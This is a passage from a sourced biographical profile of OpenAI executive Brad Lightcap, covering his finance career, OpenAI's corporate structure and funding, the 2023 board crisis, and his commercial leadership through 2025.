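# Brad Lightcap's career: from finance and Y Combinator to chief operating officer of OpenAI

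## Education, early jobs and the move to OpenAI, to 2018

Brad Lightcap is a business executive and the former chief operating officer (COO) of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He joined OpenAI in 2018 as chief financial officer and became COO in May 2022, running the business for the chief executive, Sam Altman. In April 2026 he moved to a role in special projects during a leadership reshuffle (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). On 11 August 2026 he announced that he was going to "start something new" and would stay for only a few more weeks (Forlini, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, 2026). He has since left the company.

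Before joining OpenAI, Lightcap worked for about six years, first at a bank, then at a software company and finally at an investment fund. Little about those years is public. The best evidence is a short paragraph in *Welcome x 11*, the notice in which Y Combinator introduced him and other new staff. Lightcap has added some recollections in interviews. Most of the exact dates come from journalists and bloggers who profiled him after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, and they sometimes give no source.

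### Duke University and J.P. Morgan

Lightcap studied economics and history at Duke University, according to *Brad Lightcap*, his speaker page at the Milken Institute, a conference organiser. The institute warns that speakers supply their own biographies and that it does not verify them. There is no particular reason to doubt the degree, but its year is less certain. Two weak sources give 2012. *The Invisible Architect of OpenAI's Commercial Empire* (2025) is a blog profile that cites nothing for its early dates, and *Draft:Brad Lightcap* is a Wikipedia article that a reviewer declined to publish.

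Better sources allow a rough check of his graduation year. According to Y Combinator, Lightcap started at Dropbox in 2013, and Butcher (2023) reports in *Open AI's firefighting COO is a 32-year-old ex-JPMorgan analyst* that he spent 18 months at J.P. Morgan between university and Dropbox. These dates put his graduation between the summer of 2011 and the summer of 2012, so 2012 is likely, though no primary source confirms it.

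At J.P. Morgan he was an analyst, the most junior rank in an investment bank. Investment banks advise companies on buying or selling businesses and on raising money by issuing shares or debt. Analysts build spreadsheets that project a company's revenue and costs to estimate its worth, and they prepare the presentations that senior bankers use to try to win clients. Lightcap worked in the bank's healthcare group, according to Y Combinator, and in New York, according to Butcher. *The Invisible Architect* dates the job from June 2012 to October 2013, or 16 months, while Butcher says it lasted 18. None of these accounts names a deal he worked on.

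### Dropbox

Dropbox, an online file storage company, had gone through Y Combinator's programme in 2007. Lightcap's work at Dropbox ranged, in Y Combinator's words, from "product/partnership analytics to corporate finance and M&A". Product analytics is the study of how customers use a product, such as which free users go on to pay. Partnership analytics is mainly the study of whether deals with other companies bring in enough business to justify their cost. Corporate finance covers budgets, forecasts and fundraising, and M&A (mergers and acquisitions) is the buying and selling of whole companies.

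That sentence is the fullest reliable description of what he did at Dropbox. His later standard biography contains only the claim that he "led finance and operations initiatives" there. The phrase appears on the Milken Institute's page and, almost unchanged, in Umoh (2025), *Why CEO headhunters have this 34-year-old tech executive on their radar*, and in the notes to a podcast episode, Uncapped's *Brad Lightcap from OpenAI* (2026). These sources don't corroborate one another, since the wording most likely comes from Lightcap or his staff. The later wording also changes the claim slightly, from Y Combinator's statement that he "worked on" projects to one that he led them. Neither version names an initiative or gives a result.

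Only *The Invisible Architect* gives Lightcap a title at Dropbox, head of strategic finance. Dropbox did have a strategic finance team. A later Y Combinator staff notice, *Welcome Eric, Holly, Diego, Matt, Nic, Kenny, Kyle, Adele, Jose, Matt, Ramon*, introduced Matt Bogrand, who had led corporate finance projects on that team and also moved from Dropbox to Y Combinator's growth fund. Butcher also describes Lightcap's field as strategy and finance. But *The Invisible Architect* is not a reliable source for the claim that he ran the team. It says he spent "nearly three years" at Dropbox, although its own dates, October 2013 to January 2016, make two years and three months. It also says the job taught him how a company with a huge number of free users can make money, which is plausible, but it quotes nobody to support this.

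### YC Continuity

Y Combinator (YC) is a US investor that funds very young companies in exchange for small stakes and coaches their founders for a few months, up to a "Demo Day" when they present to other investors. Until 2015 it invested mostly at this early stage. Founders whose companies had outgrown the programme asked for more, and on 15 October 2015 Altman (2015), then YC's president, announced a fund for them, YC Continuity. StrictlyVC's *Y Combinator Tells VCs Not to Worry About Its New $700M Fund* put its size at $700 million.

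YC Continuity invested in two ways, according to a report on Altman's announcement by FinSMEs, a start-up finance news site. It undertook to buy its "pro rata" share of every funding round of every YC company valued below $300 million. When a company issues new shares to raise money, earlier investors' percentage holdings fall unless they buy some of them, and a pro rata share is enough to keep an investor's percentage steady. An investor with 5 percent of a company raising $20 million would put in $1 million. The fund could also choose to lead or join larger, later rounds, and could take a seat on the board. It invested only in YC companies.

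Ali Rowghani, Lightcap's boss, ran the fund. He had been CFO of Pixar and then CFO and later COO of Twitter, so he had already moved from finance to operations, as Lightcap would at OpenAI. According to Y Combinator's *YC Changes*, an announcement of new roles at the firm, the fund had grown in 18 months from Rowghani alone to six people.

*The Invisible Architect* gives January 2016 as Lightcap's starting date. This is credible because YC had announced the fund only three months earlier, and Altman said in March 2025 that he and Lightcap had worked together for nine years. The two men met at YC, according to the notes to *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap on The Future of Foundation Models* (2024), a joint interview on the venture capital podcast 20VC.

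That interview is the main source for his work there. In the transcript, 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, he recalls that he and Altman spent a lot of time on YC companies that were reaching the growth stage with very difficult technology, such as fusion reactors, quantum computers, self-driving cars and satellites. Lightcap looked at them as investments. He does not say which ones the fund backed on his advice, or how those investments turned out.

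These companies shared a problem he calls "binary risk". A fusion reactor either produces more energy than it consumes or it doesn't, and an investor may have to wait many years and fund several rounds to find out. OpenAI struck him as different because its systems "just kind of" kept improving, so an outsider could check its progress instead of relying on one distant result. He remembers pointing this out to Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI.

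### OpenAI in 2018

OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory. Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and others had started it in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, according to *The Invisible Architect*. In 2018 it had 40 employees, no product and no clear way of earning revenue, according to *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report on Lightcap's departure. Altman spent about half his time there and the other half on YC.

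OpenAI aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks. Altman told 20VC that the founders started from two observations about deep learning, the method of training large networks of simple computing units on data. It had begun to work, and it worked better with scale (bigger networks and more computing power). OpenAI did not begin with language models like those that later powered ChatGPT, and Altman said the details took years to work out.

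Lightcap came to know OpenAI through two of its other founders, Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. He has given two accounts of this, which differ in emphasis but can both be true. In the 2024 interview, he said he noticed OpenAI while assessing companies, raised it with Altman and then "ended up spending more time with Greg and Ilya". In his farewell message of August 2026, as summarised in Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026), he wrote that Altman made the introduction, and that the pitch was that AGI could become achievable as models scaled predictably.

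The 2018 pitch may have been more tentative than the farewell message makes it sound eight years later, with the bet largely won. If capability rises along a known curve as a laboratory spends more on computing, a finance chief can estimate roughly how much progress the money will buy, but if it rises by unexplained jumps, each larger model is a gamble. Altman said in 2024 that at the outset "we didn't know how predictably it got better with scale". Lightcap said in the same conversation that the improvement had come "at first kind of unpredictably and then more predictably". Neither man said when this changed.

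Brockman told Farnam Street, an interview podcast, that an early staff retreat in Napa had produced a three-step technical plan, which OpenAI then followed for a decade. In his recollections, Lightcap does not link the pitch he heard to those three steps.

Explaining why he joined, he told 20VC that if the systems improved with scale, OpenAI would be "really important just as an investment outcome" and would have a real effect on the world, and that he wanted to help in any way he could. This was an odd conclusion for an investor, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell and had nothing to offer investors until it created its capped-profit company, with limited returns, in 2019. But his conviction seems to have lasted. In October 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that the path towards general intelligence was "exponential but it's also ongoing".

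### The search for a finance chief

Altman, who described himself to 20VC as "financially illiterate", needed someone to manage OpenAI's money and asked Lightcap to help him find a CFO. Every candidate Lightcap approached turned him down. He says he was too embarrassed to go back to Altman with nothing, so he offered to help out himself on nights and weekends, which "turned into full time very quickly".

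Sources differ on how many people declined the job. In the 2024 interview, Lightcap said "probably 25". The podcast's producers were more definite in their notes, writing that 25 people rejected it. 王 writes that Lightcap interviewed more than 20 people, and credits the American broadcaster CNBC for the passage just before that figure. The figure therefore probably also came from CNBC, which had interviewed Lightcap. Both numbers are probably based on Lightcap's own recollection, and they do not conflict. The accounts do differ slightly on what he did, since Lightcap says he asked people whether they would want the job, while 王 says he interviewed them.

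Lightcap said only that no one wanted the job of CFO at OpenAI, which was then a small nonprofit. Nobody has publicly named a candidate, and the candidates' reasons can only be inferred. Pay may have been one of them, since a nonprofit can't offer its finance chief the shares a start-up can, which might one day be worth a fortune. The job also lacked most of a CFO's usual work, because OpenAI had no sales to forecast and no investors to report to.

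*The Invisible Architect* instead places the vacancy at Y Combinator, and says that Lightcap filled it and Altman brought him over to OpenAI later in 2018. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Lightcap told the interviewer, with Altman sitting beside him, that he had asked people to be "CFO of OpenAI", and 王 also places the vacancy at OpenAI. The blog and 王 agree that Lightcap was OpenAI's first business employee. 王 adds that he took the finance job as a stopgap, which fits his story about nights and weekends.

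Forlini and Umoh both say Lightcap joined OpenAI in 2018, but the month is less certain. The rejected Wikipedia draft gives August, which no primary source confirms. Because he started informally, the date also depends on whether one counts from the first evenings he worked for OpenAI or from the day he left YC. Either way, he was there full time before Altman, who moved over gradually and finished in the spring or summer of 2019.

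## Chief financial officer, 2018 to 2022

Lightcap took charge of OpenAI's finances when it was spending far more than its donors gave. The nonprofit spent $51.5 million in 2018, 80 percent more than in 2017, according to the tax return reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Its income that year was $30.0 million, excluding a $20 million gift that a donor had promised in 2017 and paid in 2018. The return includes the gift in 2018 income, for a total of $50.0 million, but OpenAI's own accounts had already counted it in 2017. At the end of 2018, the nonprofit's assets exceeded its liabilities by only $2.2 million.

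Staff cost $15.4 million. Rent, legal fees, travel and the other items that Siviq lists come to about $5 million, which leaves about $31 million. Most of that was probably spent on computing, since OpenAI was by then training much larger systems. The return shows 113 employees for the year, so 王's figure of 40 is probably too low.

A few rich people had paid for most of this. In 2016 Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years and Altman $10 million a year, according to court exhibits summarised in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In August 2017, during a dispute over who would control OpenAI, Musk withheld his usual quarterly $5 million, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

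Musk was not neutral, because he had wanted to control OpenAI and was by then building AI at his car company, Tesla. But OpenAI's leaders came to much the same view of how much money it would need. Altman said in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*). Donors were unlikely to give that much, so OpenAI needed investors.

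### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had created OpenAI LP, a new business that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake, but limited how much either group could earn. OpenAI (2019) called the business a "capped-profit" company and said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers.

"LP" stands for limited partnership, a business run by a general partner, in which limited partners hold a financial interest but no control. The original nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners, so the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. This condition appeared in large purple boxes at the start of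 their paperwork.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its board members to hold a financial stake at any one time, which meant at most three of the eight members in March 2019. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, including any decision to pay money out.

OpenAI negotiated the cap with each partner in advance. For first-round investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, it was 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

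The cap was generous to early investors, who gave up nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. OpenAI justified the multiple by the risk and expected to offer lower ones in later rounds. The nonprofit would receive excess profits only if OpenAI succeeded on that scale, but OpenAI thought the excess would then be far larger than what it owed its investors and staff.

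The new company soon took over most of the work. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and by 2020 it reported only 11 employees. This shift makes Lightcap's record as CFO hard to follow in figures, because private partnerships, unlike nonprofits, don't have to publish their tax returns.

The cap lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Investors can now earn unlimited returns, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, and the nonprofit, now a foundation, owns 26 percent of the company. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had broken their commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit. A jury ruled against him in May 2026, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk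 in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Microsoft's first investment

Within five months, the structure attracted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, enough to cover about 19 years of OpenAI's spending at the 2018 rate. Microsoft (2019) announced the investment on 22 July 2019. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies agreed to develop new supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

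Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. In OpenAI's announcement of the deal (2019), Brockman said that OpenAI would license some of its technology to cover the cost of computing. Building a product was the obvious way to cover it, he said, but would change the laboratory's focus. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose what to license and would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

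The companies did not disclose the exact terms. Brockman said only that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit company, according to Fortune. Microsoft was not a first-round investor, so the 100-fold cap did not apply to it, and its own cap was not public at the time.

OpenAI had at first avoided products, but in 2020 it opened a private trial of an API, a service through which outside developers could build its GPT-3 language model into their own software, according to its *Form 990* for that year. That September it also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Musk complained publicly, and in October Altman replied to him in a private message that OpenAI could not compete with Google's laboratory DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". He thought Microsoft was still the funder that would require the fewest compromises. Later that month he asked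 Musk for advice on a further Microsoft investment, according to The Verge. The $1 billion was therefore not enough, and OpenAI had to keep raising capital throughout Lightcap's years in the finance post.

### Lightcap's part

Lightcap was CFO throughout these events, but the idea of a for-profit OpenAI came before he took the job. The founders and Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, but talks broke down over Musk's demand for full control. The Verge's exhibits include proposals from September 2017 for dividing the shares. By March 2018 Microsoft had heard of the plans, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of them, GeekWire reported.

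On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a term sheet, a summary of the conditions for investors, for OpenAI LP. It contained a warning that investors could lose everything and should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". If Lightcap joined that month, as the rejected Wikipedia draft states without proof, Altman sent it within weeks of Lightcap's arrival. Lightcap could have worked on it, especially as he had started by helping out informally. He could also have done much of the detailed work in the six months before the company launched. But the exhibits that The Verge had described by 1 May 2026, in the first week of the trial, do not mention him.

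His name is also missing from OpenAI's 2019 announcements about the capped-profit company and about Microsoft. Brockman and Sutskever signed the first, and Brockman alone signed the second. This is weak evidence about who did the work, since companies rarely credit finance staff in such posts.

Lightcap does not appear in ProPublica's lists of the nonprofit's officers and best-paid employees, which come from its tax filings for 2016 to 2024. Chris Clark, the nonprofit's chief operating officer, signed its 2018 return and was responsible for its books. He and the controller, the head of accounting, were to check the return before he took it to the board's finance committee. So Lightcap does not seem to have been the nonprofit's formal finance officer. He probably worked as CFO mainly for the capped-profit company, whose staff appear on those lists only if they also had a role at the nonprofit.

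The best account of what Lightcap ran as CFO is *OpenAI leadership team update* (Altman, 2022), which announced his promotion to COO in May 2022. Altman credited him with "scaling our structure, team, and capital base" by overseeing four departments: Finance, Legal, People (OpenAI's name for human resources) and Operations. Chief executives usually praise the people they promote, but the list of departments is specific, and Altman had no obvious reason to get it wrong. The list also shows that the job had grown well beyond that of an ordinary CFO, who would not usually run legal or human resources.

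"Scaling" a structure means making it work for a larger organisation, which is a narrower claim than designing it. Forlini credits Lightcap with a role in "crafting so much of OpenAI's foundational corporate structure", but she cites no source. The documents instead support the view that the founders had settled on a for-profit company before he came, and that he helped turn it into a working business with money and staff.

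In his farewell message of August 2026, Lightcap said he had created the "first versions" of several teams, including finance, legal, human resources, corporate security, go-to-market (sales and customer support) and partnerships. The message covers all eight of his years at OpenAI, so some of these teams may date from his time as COO. Open Magazine adds government relations to the areas he worked on.

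Some of the claims also need qualifying. OpenAI already had a general counsel, David Lansky, in 2017, and he worked about 30 hours a week in 2018, according to the nonprofit's returns. Lightcap may have built the first real legal department, but he did not bring in the first lawyer. Clark had been running the nonprofit's operations since 2016. Altman wrote in 2022 that Mira Murati, who was becoming chief technology officer, had led partnerships for the past 18 months, so Lightcap's first version of that team must have come either before she took over or after his promotion. The finance claim fits the other evidence best, because OpenAI hired him for that job after a long search for someone else.

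### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Lightcap also returned to investing while he was CFO. In May 2021 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund for young companies that use AI. Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Closes $175 Million Startup Investment Fund* reports that the fund aimed for $100 million and raised more than $175 million from 14 investors, including Microsoft. Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund* cites filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that the fund began raising this money on 29 October 2021, which is probably why some accounts date the launch to the end of that year. The $175 million total comes from a May 2023 filing.

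The work was close to what Lightcap had done at YC Continuity, although these companies were younger. Coinspeaker names him and Altman as the fund's managers, and Altman wrote in May 2022 that Lightcap would "continue to manage" it as COO. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*, Ian Hathaway had also helped to run the fund since 2021, and OpenAI credits him with leading its accelerator (a training programme for start-ups) and with investments in companies such as Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers. It is less clear how Lightcap and Hathaway divided the work and which investments Lightcap chose.

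Lightcap managed the fund, but neither he nor OpenAI owned it. Like OpenAI LP, the fund was a limited partnership, in which investors supplied the money and a general partner had control. Altman personally owned the general partner, and the filing of May 2023 named him as its manager. A company that puts its name on a venture fund would normally own the general partner itself. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) described the fund as "technically separate" from OpenAI.

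This drew criticism when it became widely known in early 2024. OpenAI had marketed the fund as something like a corporate venture fund, so outsiders could reasonably have assumed that the company controlled it, as NDTV's *OpenAI Removes Sam Altman's Ownership Of Its Startup Fund* pointed out. Some OpenAI board members had also worried that Altman was using the fund to avoid being accountable to the nonprofit, according to a New York Times report quoted by Nongaap. The nonprofit's board was supposed to control everything OpenAI did, but the fund, which had OpenAI's name and money from OpenAI's partners, had a general partner that answered to Altman.

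OpenAI told Axios that Altman's control of the fund had always been temporary and was meant only to get the fund started quickly. BTW Media's *Sam Altman quits OpenAI venture fund under new structure* reports that he also had no financial stake in it. Both points may be true, but they only partly answer the criticism. Speed could explain the arrangement in 2021, but it was still in place more than two years later. The board members were worried about who controlled the fund, which is separate from whether Altman stood to profit from it.

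OpenAI changed the arrangement in a filing with the SEC dated 29 March 2024. Altman gave up ownership and control, and Hathaway took over as manager. By then the fund had raised $175 million and had more than $325 million in gross assets. The larger figure is a valuation of the fund's holdings and does not measure the cash returned to investors. In May 2024 VCPost reported that the fund had raised another $5 million.

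The journalist Kate Clark reported in *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?* that OpenAI had also been looking for an experienced venture capitalist to run the fund and was preparing to raise a second, much larger one. That suggests OpenAI no longer wanted executives with other full-time duties to do the job. Hathaway's appointment presumably ended any role Lightcap still had in managing the fund. The dispute had concerned Altman's ownership, and the criticism described here was not directed at Lightcap.

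## Chief operating officer from 2022: duties and record

On 5 May 2022 Altman announced that Lightcap would become COO and "expand his focus", which suggests that he kept the four departments he had overseen as CFO. He also kept the Startup Fund. His new task was to work on business and commercial strategy with the Applied AI teams, which turned OpenAI's research into products.

Altman did not put Lightcap in charge of those teams. Murati became chief technology officer in recognition of her work leading research, product and partnerships, so she presumably continued to lead all three. Brockman became president, a new post that combined programming with company strategy. At the time, he was training OpenAI's main AI systems. Clark became head of the nonprofit and took on some strategic projects.

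Lightcap's later official biography, on the Milken Institute's site, describes a more commercial job. He oversaw "business, operations, and strategic partnerships across Research, Applied AI, and Go-To-Market". Partnerships had therefore moved from Murati to him, at least in part, and the description no longer mentioned finance, legal or human resources. The mention of research probably refers to deals that the researchers needed, such as licences for text to train models on, rather than to research he directed.

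### The finance post after 2022

Altman named no new CFO in May 2022. On 10 June 2024, OpenAI announced that it had appointed Sarah Friar to the post (OpenAI, 2024). She was a former CFO of the payments company Square and had since run the social network Nextdoor. Lightcap most likely supervised finance himself in the two years before her appointment, since he had overseen the department before his promotion and Altman gave it to nobody else.

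The Hindu called Friar OpenAI's "first chief financial officer", but Forlini and others report that Lightcap held that title from 2018 to 2022. The newspaper was probably wrong, and OpenAI's own announcement did not call Friar the first. The mistake is understandable because neither Altman's 2022 post nor the Milken Institute biography mentions that Lightcap had been CFO.

### The decision to release ChatGPT

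About six months after the promotion, OpenAI's executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. Lightcap described the meeting to CNBC about a year later, in an interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. He said Altman usually moves quickly between topics, so spending that long on one "meant it was important".

Some of those present doubted that the chatbot was the right thing to do or worth their time. OpenAI had a limited number of GPUs, the chips that run its models, and a free chatbot would presumably compete for them with paying developers. OpenAI also thought of itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses, while ChatGPT was for the general public. Altman favoured "just trying it". He thought there was something important and personal about communicating with a model through text.

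These were largely commercial questions, so they fell within Lightcap's new duties. OODA Loop's excerpt gives Altman's position but not Lightcap's. Lightcap told the story after ChatGPT had become a huge success, which may have made Altman's side of the argument sound better than it did at the time.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with low expectations. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and about 100 million weekly users a year later. In early 2024, Lightcap said OpenAI still had the "fortunate problem" of more demand than it could immediately meet, in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop.

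OpenAI soon began charging for the chatbot. According to Techzine, it launched ChatGPT Plus, a subscription for individuals, in February 2023 and ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large organisations with more security and privacy protection, that August. *The Invisible Architect* credits Lightcap with leading the launch of Plus at $20 a month, and Umoh credits him with Enterprise. The Enterprise claim is safer because selling to businesses was clearly part of his job.

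### The dismissal of Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because, it said, he was "not consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company soon after. Murati became interim chief executive. Many employees learned of the change from OpenAI's public blog, according to a post by Brockman cited in Tong's *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"*.

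Lightcap wrote to the staff the next morning in a memo that Axios published in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says*. He said the decision had taken "us all by surprise" and that he and his colleagues had since spoken to the board several times. He said "definitively" that neither "malfeasance" nor the company's conduct in finance, business, safety, security or privacy had prompted the decision. He blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

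The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because the board had not publicly accused Altman of any of the things Lightcap ruled out. But the board blamed Altman, saying he had failed to be candid, while the breakdown in communication Lightcap described could have been the fault of either side. "Definitively" was a strong word for Lightcap to use, since he was not on the board and had learned of its decision only the day before.

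The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal and was to report to OpenAI's board. Fortune (2024) reported that the SEC had also opened an investigation. According to a 2024 headline listed by Gwern, a research website, the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors. That question relates to financial practices, which Lightcap had ruled out as the reason for the dismissal, but the investigation does not show that the board acted because of them.

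Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit gave a fuller account in May 2026 of why the board had dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written to the board in 2023 about a "consistent pattern of lying", but said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

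Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati, in testimony that bears directly on the memo, said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book excerpt in which the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey also describes a dispute over what Altman told the directors about safety review.

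Lightcap may still have been right that no safety failure caused the dismissal. But if the directors distrusted what Altman told them about safety reviews, safety was more relevant to their decision than Lightcap implied in his memo. At the trial, Altman gave an explanation much like Lightcap's, attributing the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice.

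Lightcap also used the memo to try to keep the company running, telling staff that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and that Murati had the executives' "full support as CEO". According to Umoh, he personally contacted about 40 clients in 48 hours and later told Bloomberg that OpenAI had kept every customer. Both claims seem to rest on his own account, but one customer has described something similar. Ting Cai, chief data officer of the Japanese technology company Rakuten, said OpenAI's senior managers quickly assured him that Altman had done nothing wrong, and Rakuten kept working with them. The Financial Times article containing his account, reprinted by the NZ Herald, does not name the managers.

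Altman returned three days after the memo, under a new board. By then nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed an open letter, and many were threatening to resign. Lightcap's part in the return is less well documented. *The Invisible Architect*, a blog, cites a Bloomberg report that he, Murati and Jason Kwon, another executive, pressed for a new board. This is plausible, but the blog gets Kwon's first name wrong, so it is a poor source for the details. The memo is better evidence. In it Lightcap wrote that he and his colleagues were discussing "options regarding our path forward" with the directors and shared the staff's concerns about how the board had handled the dismissal, but he did not call for Altman's return.

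He said little about the crisis afterwards. In December 2023 he said it had "brought the company together in a way that is hard to describe" (Business Today, 2023) and thanked customers and partners for their support.

### Building the sales teams

OpenAI began building a sales team in 2022, months before ChatGPT made the company famous, according to Holmes and Sarraf in *Birth of a Salesman*. Lightcap expanded its go-to-market teams from about 50 people to more than 700 by mid-2025, according to 王. This total included sales representatives and staff in customer success (helping clients use what they had bought), developer relations and partnerships. In August 2025 OODA Loop reported more than 500 people in the enterprise sales team alone. For comparison, the whole company had about 1,200 employees in April 2024.

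Microsoft was already selling OpenAI's models through Azure, where 18,000 customers were buying them in October 2023. But according to the NZ Herald's reprint, OpenAI kept a larger share of the revenue from direct sales, which gave it a reason to pay for its own sales force.

Developers could usually sign up for OpenAI's API without talking to anyone, but large companies considering ChatGPT Enterprise wanted demonstrations, a trial and a long security review, according to the software sales site SaaStr. OpenAI sold Enterprise by annual subscription to teams of more than 150 people. Smaller teams could buy ChatGPT Team for $25 to $30 per user per month.

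Others helped Lightcap build this organisation. SaaStr's account of how the Enterprise sales team started comes from a head of go-to-market whom it names as Maggie Holt, and The Information's *OpenAI's Sales Chief Sees 'Paradigm Shift' in Corporate AI Spending* is an interview with Giancarlo Lionetti, the chief commercial officer. Lightcap was the senior executive over the teams, but the sources do not show how he divided the work with Holt or Lionetti.

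OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, passed $2 billion in December 2023. It was about $6 billion at the start of 2025 and $12 billion seven months later, according to Fortune (2025), which took the numbers from The Information.

The number of business users rose too, although most of these figures come from Lightcap or OpenAI. At the beginning of 2024 Lightcap said that about 260 companies were using ChatGPT Enterprise and that thousands more were waiting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has 600,000 individual users for ChatGPT Enterprise*. He told Bloomberg that the product had grown from about 150,000 individual users that January to more than 600,000 by April, according to the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT Enterprise quadruples user numbers in first quarter*.

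Tech Economy (2025) reported more than 2 million paying business users in February 2025, and TBPN Digest's *Brad Lightcap on GPT-5's cross-industry impact* (2025) put Enterprise at 5 million seats that August. These later totals may cover more products than the earlier ones, so they are only roughly comparable. Seats are also an imperfect guide to income, since OpenAI was by then offering ChatGPT to US government agencies for $1 a year.

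In early 2024, a member of Lightcap's team told the Financial Times that many companies were only experimenting, and the finance chief of one large business told the paper he was surprised by how little his peers were paying OpenAI. Two years later, most of OpenAI's business still came from consumer products such as ChatGPT, according to Runtime's *How OpenAI plans to win over the enterprise*, and its rival Anthropic was thought to have about 40 percent of business spending on large language models. The rise in total revenue is a poor measure of Lightcap's sales teams because much of it came from individuals who subscribed without dealing with a salesperson.

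### Deals with publishers

Lightcap also led OpenAI's negotiations with media companies, whose articles it wanted to use to train its models and to display in ChatGPT. By early 2024 OpenAI had agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer and was talking to dozens of others, including CNN, Fox and Time, according to OODA Loop's excerpt from that year's interview. By April it had also reached agreements with the French newspaper Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa. Umoh later credited Lightcap with securing an agreement with Time.

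While Lightcap was trying to persuade publishers to sell licences to OpenAI, the New York Times was suing the company for using its articles without permission. He told Bloomberg that the suit was "without merit" and that most of what he heard from the industry was positive. In the interview excerpted by OODA Loop, he acknowledged that relations between media and technology companies had often been bad over the previous 20 years, but said they did not have to stay that way.

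### Reputation

By 2025 some recruiters saw Lightcap as a future chief executive. Umoh wrote that his name came up repeatedly when Fortune was compiling a list of rising executives, though he was ineligible because OpenAI was not in the Fortune 500. The head of one executive search practice called him "a total genius". 20VC, in its notes to the 2024 interview, credited him with OpenAI's "incredible scaling" of sales and partnerships, and Open Magazine described him as one of the executives "behind the machine".

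These are opinions, and the recruiter spoke anonymously. Umoh's main evidence for Lightcap's commercial success was also out of date. In January 2025 she wrote that ChatGPT Enterprise had 260 paying customers and 100,000 registered users, but Lightcap had announced more than 600,000 users nine months earlier.

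## The wider role of March 2025 and how it ended

On 24 March 2025 Altman expanded Lightcap's role again without changing his title. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), he wrote that Lightcap would oversee "business and day-to-day operations" and "lead our global deployment", with a focus on business strategy, key partnerships, infrastructure and operational excellence. Lightcap held this wider role for just over a year, but other executives took over parts of it well before he gave it up.

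### What the job covered

Altman did not define these duties, and some of them overlap. Day-to-day operations include many decisions that would otherwise go to the chief executive. Global deployment means getting OpenAI's models to users and organisations around the world, as distinct from researching and training them. It included international expansion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO’s role as Altman focuses on research and products*. For a software company, that mostly involves opening offices abroad, hiring local staff and complying with local law.

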